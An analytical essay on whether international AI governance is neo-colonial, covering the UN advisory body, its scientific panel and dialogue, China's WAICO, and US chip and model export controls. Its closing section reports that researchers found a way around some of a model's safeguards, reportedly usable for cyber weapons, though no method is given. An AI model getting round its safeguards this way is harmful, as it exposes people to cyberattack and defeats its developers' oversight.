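The figure for countries in all seven initiatives is less significant than it seems. The seven countries are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was the G7's own, so no other country could have been in all seven. The body also left out three UN texts on AI: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024.

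The figure of 118 is better evidence, because the summit hosts could have invited more countries. It supports the critics' claim that rich countries draft the rules without the South. But apart from the Council of Europe's convention, these texts are not binding, so a country's absence from the discussions does not show that it has come under outside control.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI warned that if a few developers or their home countries governed AI, most people would have to live with the effects "without their having any say".

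### Why the body did not recommend an agency

The body gave two main reasons. Its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The second reason is purely political, and the body openly limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

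It also doubted the comparison with the IAEA, partly for the usual reasons that AI has much wider uses than nuclear technology and that companies as well as governments hold its most powerful forms. The IAEA's bargain, it argued, also concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and it expected AI weapons to be neither. It thought a closer model for sharing benefits was CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries pool money, scientists and equipment, though AI would need something less centralised.

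But the body did not reject an agency for good. It suggested three developments that might justify one:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI is becoming "superintelligent"

The first two closely resemble the prohibitions in Chesterman's 2021 design. The agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations, and promote peaceful uses. Such an agency would be very close to what most people mean by an "IAEA for AI".

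Waiting for such signs is a problem because an agency takes time to build. The IAEA opened about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. The UN's scientific panel has since estimated that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least six times over the same period. The advisory body recognised that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed having scientists keep watch and leaving the decision to member states, which gives earlier warning but doesn't shorten the time needed to set up an agency.

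The body's choice of enforcement models is also surprising. It praised the FATF for penalising countries that ignore its standards, and described the penalty as reputational. Its list of lessons from other institutions did not mention the investment that grey-listed countries lose, or that most of the governments that follow the FATF's rules have no vote on them. An AI agency on that model could reproduce the exclusion the body had just documented.

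### A floor under the AI divide

The body put more effort into its proposals for capacity, meaning the skills, data and computing power a country needs to use AI well. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters that could train large models was in a developing country, and only one African country appeared in the top 300. The body admitted that this ranking was a rough guide, because most of the machines on it lack the chips advanced AI needs.

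The advisory body proposed a network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, to offer training, data and computing time. A global fund would help pay for them with money and donations in kind from governments and companies. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", but the body said it could not promise poor countries equipment that even the richest struggled to get. The money might pay to train a small model to advise farmers in their own language, for example, or help local developers adapt an open model.

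This resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation in being useful, modest and dependent on what donors choose to give. Unlike the proposals by Chesterman and Belfield, the advisory body's plan did not offer help in return for promises or membership. This favours poorer countries, which could take the help without accepting anyone's rules on AI.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly established the panel and the conference in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Member states had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, but what they created was smaller than the advisory body had recommended.

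| Recommended in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and reports on new risks | A panel with an annual summary report and briefs on topics it chooses |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year, for up to two days |
| A capacity network and a global fund | Guterres announced both in July 2026 |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support from existing UN staff and budgets |

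The rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are fairer to developing countries than the rules for the IAEA's Board. Leading in AI does not entitle a country to a seat. The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must choose one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference, must be split the same way.

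Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that neither body can regulate or enforce anything. The resolution relies on voluntary contributions to help delegates from developing countries travel to meetings, though donors must make their contributions public. The Assembly will decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 2027–28 session.

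### The vote and the American objection

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, and Guterres sent his list of 40 to the Assembly.

The Assembly would probably have approved the list without a vote on 12 February 2026, but the United States asked for one. Speaking "with sovereignty in mind", the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. Neither body can regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a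 warning about what might follow them.

The list of panel members passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member because of his post at a state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the group's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance.

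The developing countries' caucus wanted the UN to do more about AI, and the country with the most AI compute appealed to its sovereignty, which is almost the reverse of what the neo-colonial argument predicts. The United States also lost, because it has no veto in the Assembly. But the defeat did it very little harm, since the panel has no power over American companies.

### Who sits on the panel

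The former IAEA insider who wrote in Envoy was reminded of Vienna, where the IAEA is based, when Guterres presented the panel. The essay's main claim is that more than two-thirds of the panel's members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there.

The United Nations' published list, *Panel Members*, does not support this. It gives one nationality for each person, which puts 19 members in the North (counting Russia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Australia) and 21 in the South (counting China, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates). "More than two-thirds" would mean at least 27, so at least eight of the 21 would also have to hold a Northern passport. Some may, but the list doesn't record second nationalities. Moving China's two members and those from Singapore, Turkey and the Emirates to the North would raise its total only to 24. The essay also counts 40 countries,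 but there are 37, because China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The essay is right, however, that most members work for institutions in the North or for multinational technology companies. Seven of the 21 Southern members hold posts at North American or European universities, including co-chair Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a professor at Columbia, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, who teaches at Princeton. Together with the 19 Northern members, they make up 26 of the panel's 40 members, or 65%. Another Southern member, from Ethiopia, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

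The limit of two members per nationality does little to restrain the United States, the country with the most AI. Two members are listed as American, but at least eleven hold posts at American universities or companies, including a French member at Google DeepMind, a German at Meta and an Italian at Salesforce. The panel does require members to disclose conflicts of interest.

Africa has eight members, or 20% of the panel, compared with 14% of the seats on the IAEA's Board. Four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. This does not make them less African, and Táíwò would object strongly to the suggestion that it does. Envoy's criticism is more about institutions. If a Senegalese expert serves on the panel while working at Princeton, much of the experience she gains will benefit Princeton, and Senegal will still lack a laboratory that can advise its government.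 An expert who works abroad can also help build institutions at home. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

The recorded votes and abstentions add up to 121, so 72 of the 193 member states took no part in the vote. According to the essay, small island states and smaller African countries were absent far more often than European and North American ones, and absence "often signals quiet dissatisfaction".

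Seventy-two countries were absent, but the author is guessing at the reason and quotes no diplomat who stayed away. A country with a small mission in New York may simply miss votes. Another may have lost its vote because it was two years behind with its UN dues. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. Others may not have wanted to oppose Washington in public, which would matter more to the charge of neo-colonialism than dislike of the panel, but there is no evidence for this either. Dissatisfaction with the panel is also hard to reconcile with the Group of 77's support for it. Comparing attendance at other recorded votes that month would at least show whether 72 absences were unusual.

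### The panel's findings and the complaint about redistribution

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, when it elected Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to Hossain (2026), in *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*.

The panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It also found that reliable ways to control AI agents lagged behind what the agents could do. The panel said that countries differ in how much they can influence AI's development, as well as in how much they can use it. It warned that countries that rely on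 foreign models and cloud services for AI risk "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". Nkrumah would have recognised this problem, though the panel was describing dependence on companies and did not accuse anyone of directing a government's policy.

*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), a commentary for Tech Policy Press, credits the panel with confronting the concentration of AI more directly than earlier UN documents, but objects that the panel proposes nothing that would redistribute control. The panel wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which requires private investment, and most of the equipment and software will come from the companies that already dominate. A country that builds its own data centre through a domestic firm can still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's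 cloud and OpenAI's models. McNeil expects the Global Fund for AI to have the same defect if technology companies supply it with computing time and models.

The panel can reasonably reply that the Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to redistribute control over AI. His criticism therefore applies more to the governments that wrote the mandate than to the panel. He also treats the fund as the panel's idea, although the advisory body had recommended one in 2024.

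But the panel can compare policies even though it may not prescribe them. The advisory body modelled it on the UN's climate panel, which regularly assesses what different measures would achieve without telling governments which to adopt. The AI panel plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work. It could use the brief to estimate how prices, safety and investment would change if countries pooled their chip purchases, required cloud companies to let customers switch providers, or paid for public computing centres. This would give ministers evidence on redistribution, which McNeil finds missing, without exceeding the panel's mandate.

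McNeil's worry about the fund depends on what the donors give. A company can withdraw free computing time on its own cloud, and a ministry that relied on it would have reason to keep the company happy. Computers that the fund had bought and installed in a regional centre would be much harder to withdraw. The IAEA solved a similar problem by owning the uranium in its fuel bank. But chips wear out and become outdated, so an AI fund would need a steady income to replace them.

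### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, promised every government "an equal seat" and said developing countries would help shape the outcome instead of attending as observers.

All 193 UN member states could attend. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts the number of countries at more than 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Even the lower figure shows much wider participation than in the seven initiatives that the advisory body studied. If all 163 were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least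 88 of the 118 countries that had belonged to none of those initiatives attended the Geneva meeting.

In the six months before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. This fits the critics' suspicion that experts worry about dangerous AI while governments want useful AI. The published result doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, so it doesn't establish a split between North and South.

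The co-chairs wrote a summary, but the participants reached no binding agreement. The summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for helping developing countries to build and govern AI as well as use it. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues later that month were divided. Some saw the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

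*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres used the occasion to announce the Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network. He is about to step down after ten years, so his successor will have to find the money. In November he went further and called for a global framework with independent oversight.

### A seat without powers

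Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is neo-colonial in Nkrumah's sense. Every state had a say in their rules, no state has to obey either body, and a country that ignores them loses nothing. The General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority, can change their mandates.

The panel and the Dialogue are this fair largely because so little depends on them. Ghana can question American officials in Geneva, but it can't use the Dialogue to inspect an American laboratory or reverse a US decision about who may buy chips. The countries with the most AI gave up very little by agreeing to equal seats, though the United States objected even to that.

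The bargain still has some value for countries that had been left out. A ministry with no AI specialists gets the same evidence as the American government, at the same time and free of charge. It can cite a UN panel on the danger of losing control when it negotiates with a cloud company. Its diplomats also gain experience of a subject few of them had dealt with before.

A more ambitious defence is that adding powers to a fair body may be easier than making a powerful body fair. The IAEA's experience suggests that making a powerful body fair is hard, since its members approved an enlargement of the Board in 1999 that has still not come into force. But it is doubtful that adding powers would be easier. The Assembly can create a panel by majority vote, but it can't oblige a state to admit inspectors. That would take a treaty, which the states with the largest AI companies would have to join.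 The IAEA did greatly expand its inspections after a modest start, but its Statute included the right to inspect from the beginning, and both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The developing countries could still ask for more at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on priorities for AI governance before the Assembly reviews both bodies. One modest request would be for a place where states voluntarily share reports of serious AI incidents, which the advisory body recommended but the resolution left out. Another would be to let the panel send written questions to the largest developers and publish their answers and refusals. Companies could still refuse to answer, but governments without laboratories of their own would know which ones had refused.

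## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's dialogue in Geneva ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it, and no Western country was among the founders. WAICO should not count as neo-colonial if the term requires Western authorship, but if the problem is control by any dominant power, a Chinese organisation could be as neo-colonial as an American one.

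### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai agreement

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short policy statement that President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the version it submitted to a UN commission, China (2025) described AI governance as a common task for all countries and gave development and security equal weight. It also called for a stronger voice for developing countries and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

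Another of the initiative's principles is that countries supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply. This is close to Nkrumah's concern, because it limits how a supplier may use the power it gains from a sale. But the initiative is only a declaration, so a government whose Chinese supplier ignored this principle would have nowhere to appeal.

In 2023 China supported talks on an international AI institution within the UN framework. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xi discussed it with Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the resulting organisation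 is outside the UN system. China still takes part in the UN's panel and Dialogue, but it did not wait for the General Assembly to agree on anything stronger.

### Who joined

No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed two weeks later. The table assumes that AsiaOne's count of 12 Asian founders excludes China, because AsiaOne's figures otherwise add up to 28 rather than 29.

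| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |
| **All** | **29** | **8** | **37** |

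WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, about a fifth of the UN's membership and less than a quarter of the number of countries that sent delegations to Geneva.

Mexico, Argentina and Colombia did not sign in July. India, Nigeria and South Africa are not among the two dozen members named in official statements and news reports, though these sources do not name several African and Asian founders. The reports do not explain the absences. India has clear reasons to stay out, since it has a disputed border with China and is its main rival in Asia. Smaller countries may be waiting to see whether the organisation achieves anything.

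Some governments may also be wary of the United States. The State Department drafted a letter warning 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI to avoid "duplicative initiatives", according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. The letter therefore cannot explain decisions that governments made in July, but it suggests that joining could have negative consequences.

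### Votes, functions and powers

Russia has published the text of the agreement. Anna Sytnik, a member of an expert council on Russia's part in the BRICS group, outlines it in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article in the newspaper Kommersant. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation that is open to states and deals only with civilian AI. Every member has a vote in its council, which is to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by what appears to be a two-thirds majority.

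On paper, WAICO's voting system is much more equal than the IAEA's. Togo can vote in WAICO's council whenever China can, but it can vote in the IAEA's Board only when it holds an elected seat. If all 38 WAICO members voted and the threshold is two-thirds, a proposal would need 26 votes. China would need 25 other members to pass one, and any 13 members could block it, including the 13 African members by themselves.

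WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. WAICO can therefore help set standards, though it is unclear whether members would have to adopt them. Neither RCC's list nor the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes inspections or penalties. Despite its name and its treaty, WAICO is not an "IAEA for AI", because it has more in common with the IAEA's technical cooperation programme than with its inspectorate.

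WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai. It is less clear from the published accounts how members will divide the costs and who will choose the head of the secretariat. Even with equal votes, a member that paid most of the budget could decide which projects went ahead, as donors to the IAEA do when they earmark funds. WAICO could limit this by capping each member's share, as the UN does at 22% of its regular budget.

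China was the first to ratify the agreement, which the standing committee of its legislature approved on 6 November, as Beijing Daily (2026) reported. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). China and Russia, the two most powerful members, are the only ones known to have gone beyond signing.

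### China's case and the UN's welcome

The Chinese government presents WAICO as an answer to the exclusion of poorer countries. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called it a response to the Global South's wish to bridge the digital divide. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the official newspaper Economic Daily, argues that AI governance lags behind the technology's rapid progress, is fragmented and leaves developing countries badly under-represented.

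The UN advisory body's figures support China's complaint about representation. Its complaint about fragmentation is less convincing because it has just added another organisation. China could reply that the UN's bodies have little money and no power, and that countries without AI specialists need help now. That is a fair reason to start a training programme, but a weaker one for harmonising technical standards among 38 countries, because the ITU, where almost every country has a seat, already works on them.

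Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so this is the government's own account of the speech, with quotations it selected. Even as quoted, the phrase is a description of WAICO's origins, not a judgement of its merits. Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That supports a wider membership, but it would count equally against WAICO if Beijing and Alibaba came to run it.

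Several people from member states have been more enthusiastic. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. In *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, a column for Pakistan Today, Khalid (2026) welcomed the agreement as a claim to digital sovereignty. Another Pakistani columnist, Hasan Muhammad, wrote in China Economic Net's *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that unilateral governance was giving way to a more representative form. In *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*, Feng and Zhang (2026) used interviews with a UN official and an Uzbek technologist to describe Chinese AI as "accessible, affordable and applicable".

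Most of this praise comes from Pakistan and Central Asia, which have close ties to Beijing, and much of it appeared in Chinese state media, so it is poor evidence of opinion in Africa or Latin America. Brazil's and Indonesia's decisions to join are more informative, because both are large democracies with other partners to choose from, and Indonesia showed over the Osaka Track that it will refuse a text it dislikes. Táíwò's objection to the critics of Western institutions also applies here, since it would be condescending to assume that these governments were duped because the institution they joined is Chinese.

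### Dependence on Chinese AI

Sytnik describes a paradox in which most states discuss AI's rules while a few control the models, computing power, data and standards. She asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or simply extend China's influence. It could extend China's influence in three main ways.

One way WAICO could affect how much its members depend on Chinese companies is through standards. Suppose it recommended a format for exchanging medical images and Togo's health ministry wrote that format into its contracts. If any company could use the format freely, the ministry could replace a Chinese supplier with a Brazilian or American one, and would be more independent than before. If the format relied on a Chinese company's patents or equipment, changing supplier could mean rebuilding the hospitals' systems. Chinese companies have seen the commercial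 value of standards. In 2019 several of them, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition at the ITU. American and European companies pursue the same advantage elsewhere, so it is sensible to examine each standard, whoever suggested it.

Another is through the models themselves. Alibaba's Qwen family of open-weight models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to ChinaTechNews, which cites figures from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, so there are fewer users than downloads, but Qwen's lead is too large to dismiss. Developers had also built more than 300,000 other models on it.

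This is a milder kind of dependence than renting a model over the internet. A hospital in Addis Ababa that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if Ethiopia quarrels with China. But it would fall behind if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, and it would probably still be running the model on American chips. This dependence also has little to do with WAICO, because countries can download Qwen on the same terms whether or not they are members.

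The models also carry political assumptions. Chinese rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often repeat the government's position on Taiwan or refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Anyone who objects to the secular values in OpenAI's models should object to this too. The remedy in both cases is to retrain the model, which is easier if the model is open. Some developers have done this to remove Chinese censorship, but many ministries lack the skills.

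The third way is through the doctrine of digital sovereignty. In a position paper of July 2026, China wrote that countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology, ChinaTechNews reports. Nkrumah would have agreed that foreigners should not make that choice. But the doctrine protects governments rather than citizens. A ruler who wants to watch the opposition with Chinese cameras could cite it against critics at home and abroad. Members such as Belarus and Iran will probably like this reading, while Brazil may prefer one about industry. Because each member has a vote, WAICO could end up defending either reading.

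### The five questions put to WAICO

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), hosts its headquarters, hosted the signing and very probably wrote the first draft of its founding text. No known public record shows what the other founders changed. The drafting of the IAEA's statute seventy years ago is better documented, and historians can check who asked for which changes to the American draft. If WAICO's founders accepted a finished Chinese text, that text has the same fault that critics find in Western rules. WAICO's future rules may be fairer, because the other members can easily outvote China.

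*Whom do the rules bind?* Nothing in the reported terms exempts China, which makes them fairer than the NPT's. But an organisation with no inspectors puts little burden on any member, and China benefits more from this than other members do because it leads them in AI. Xi promised in Shanghai to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" through China's own laws and standards. Tanzania gets no right to check whether Alibaba or DeepSeek follows them, although an accident with one of their models could affect Tanzanians.

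Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Divided equally, that would be about eight places a year for each country. A few well-trained officials could make a real difference in a ministry that has none, but they would not build a national AI industry. Chinese companies may gain more, because officials who learn on their systems are likely to buy them later. The training would still have value, and American scholarships and software can benefit American companies in the same way.

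*Can a state refuse without heavy loss?* Formally it can, because WAICO has no trade penalties of the kind Trager and colleagues propose, and countries that stay out keep access to Chinese models. In practice, some members had less freedom than others. Laos owes roughly half of its foreign public debt to China and would have found it awkward to decline an invitation from Beijing, though that does not show that China threatened Laos or that Laos wanted to decline. The only documented pressure so far is the State Department's draft, which would push countries not to join. If a small country came under pressure from both sides, its decision could depend less on the terms of WAICO's treaty than on which power it most needed to avoid offending.

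*Can the governed change the rules?* Members have the votes to do so, and no reported veto would stop them. But WAICO's staff will work in China, the country with the most at stake, whereas the IAEA's founders put its headquarters in Austria, a small neutral state with no nuclear programme to protect. WAICO could still appoint a director from another member, recruit widely, and publish its budget and votes. China would lose little by accepting these rules now, so a refusal would suggest that it wants to keep control.

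### Western authorship or any dominant author

On this evidence, WAICO is not neo-colonial, because its members can vote, it has almost no power to compel them, and they can apparently ignore its advice without losing anything. The UN's panel and Dialogue are not neo-colonial for nearly the same reasons, none of which depends on WAICO being Chinese.

Suppose the United States had proposed WAICO, put the secretariat in San Francisco, offered 5,000 places on American courses and published no record of the drafting. Critics would rightly ask whether its standards favoured Google, and they should ask whether WAICO's favour Alibaba. If equal votes and the freedom to stay out are a good defence of WAICO, they would be a good defence of the American version too. A critic who condemned the American version but excused WAICO would be objecting to the United States, which is a different argument from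 Nkrumah's.

Colonial history is still a reason to be more suspicious of Western authors. European powers ruled most of Africa and China ruled none of it, so a Ghanaian official may reasonably trust Beijing more than London. But the past is a weak guide to how a supplier will behave, and Nkrumah warned that a country could exchange one controlling power for another.

The charge of neo-colonialism should therefore apply to any state or company that makes rules for countries that depend on it and cannot change those rules or safely refuse them. In AI, this currently describes Western governments and companies more often than China, since most of the world's computing power is American. It could describe China better if Chinese models and equipment became hard to replace and WAICO's standards became conditions for Chinese loans.

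A vote against China would be a useful test of how equal WAICO's members are. Members could propose, for example, that developers report serious failures of their models to the council. Nearly all the burden would fall on Chinese companies, because no other member has comparable ones. If 26 members passed the rule and China obeyed it, Togo would have more influence over a leading AI power than Togo has yet had through the UN. But if poorer members dropped the proposal after a call from Beijing, their formal equality on the council would give them very little power in practice.

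## American control of chips and models in the absence of an agency

Without an AI agency, American export controls are the strongest rules on who may have advanced chips and models. American companies design most of the leading chips and run many of the leading models, so the US government can limit a Nairobi laboratory's access to them without a treaty. The case for rejecting an agency as neo-colonial therefore depends partly on whether these controls are better.

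### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It divided the world into three groups, exempting 18 allies and setting limits for about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

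| Group | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 18 allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | No national limit |
| Limited | About 120 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | About 50,000 H100s or their equivalent per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Barred | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

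With 50,000 H100s, a country in the middle group could have carried out one 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations at a time, but not two. The rule also gave these countries several ways to get more:

- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national limit.
- A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its limit.
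- A local company that met American security standards could apply for permission to install up to about 320,000 H100s over two years.
- A cloud company from the United States or an exempt ally could apply once for permission to build in many countries, provided it put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule covered model weights (a model's trained parameters) as well as chips. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to countries outside the exempt group, but they did not need one for open-weight models.

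No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia was exempt. But the middle group also included Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore and Switzerland, so the rule did not divide the world neatly into North and South. Arms embargoes put Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some of the world's poorest countries, in the barred group with China.

Most African countries were far below the limit and could have bought what they needed through small orders. The rule would have mattered more to India, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic limit as Malta, with about half a million. An American cloud company could have built a large data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one could. The rule would have let countries in the middle group rent plenty of computing power but made it hard for them to own much.

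Other governments had little say. They could send comments until 15 May 2025, but companies had to start complying the same day (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department said in a statement quoted by Just Security that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The department also complained that the rule had reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Foreign objections therefore seem to have had some influence, but only because a new administration chose to consider them.

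### Deals and export packages

Older chip controls stayed in force after the United States withdrew the Diffusion rule. They require licences for exports to China and to a list of other countries that includes Afghanistan, Azerbaijan and Bahrain. Most of Africa and Latin America is not on that list, so buyers there had more freedom than they would have had under the Diffusion rule.

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, considered several possible replacements for the rule, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and direct deals with individual countries. The Trump administration has since favoured deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips each. Malawi would have much less to bargain with than the Gulf states, which could offer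 Washington money, energy and an alliance.

The administration also wants to sell other countries a complete American "AI stack". An executive order of July 2025 created an export programme with four main terms:

- Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre services, models, security and applications, for instance in health or farming.
- Each proposal names the target countries and states who will build, own and operate the data centres.
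- The US government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, investment and technical help.
- Every package must comply with American export controls and rules about who may use the technology.

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, announced at a summit in India that companies from partner countries could contribute to the packages.

These terms do not force a country to buy, and they allow local ownership of a data centre. Nkrumah accepted foreign investment that served a government's own plan, and a ministry could use an American package in this way. The risk is that, after the sale, the buyer would still depend on the United States for new chips, updates and access to models, and the export rules could change.

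American terms for chip exports have changed often. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, said in July that it would allow them again, and in August agreed to take 15% of the revenue. A government that plans a hospital network or a university over ten years can't easily rely on terms like these.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could control access to models as well as chips. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government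 directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that much weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws.

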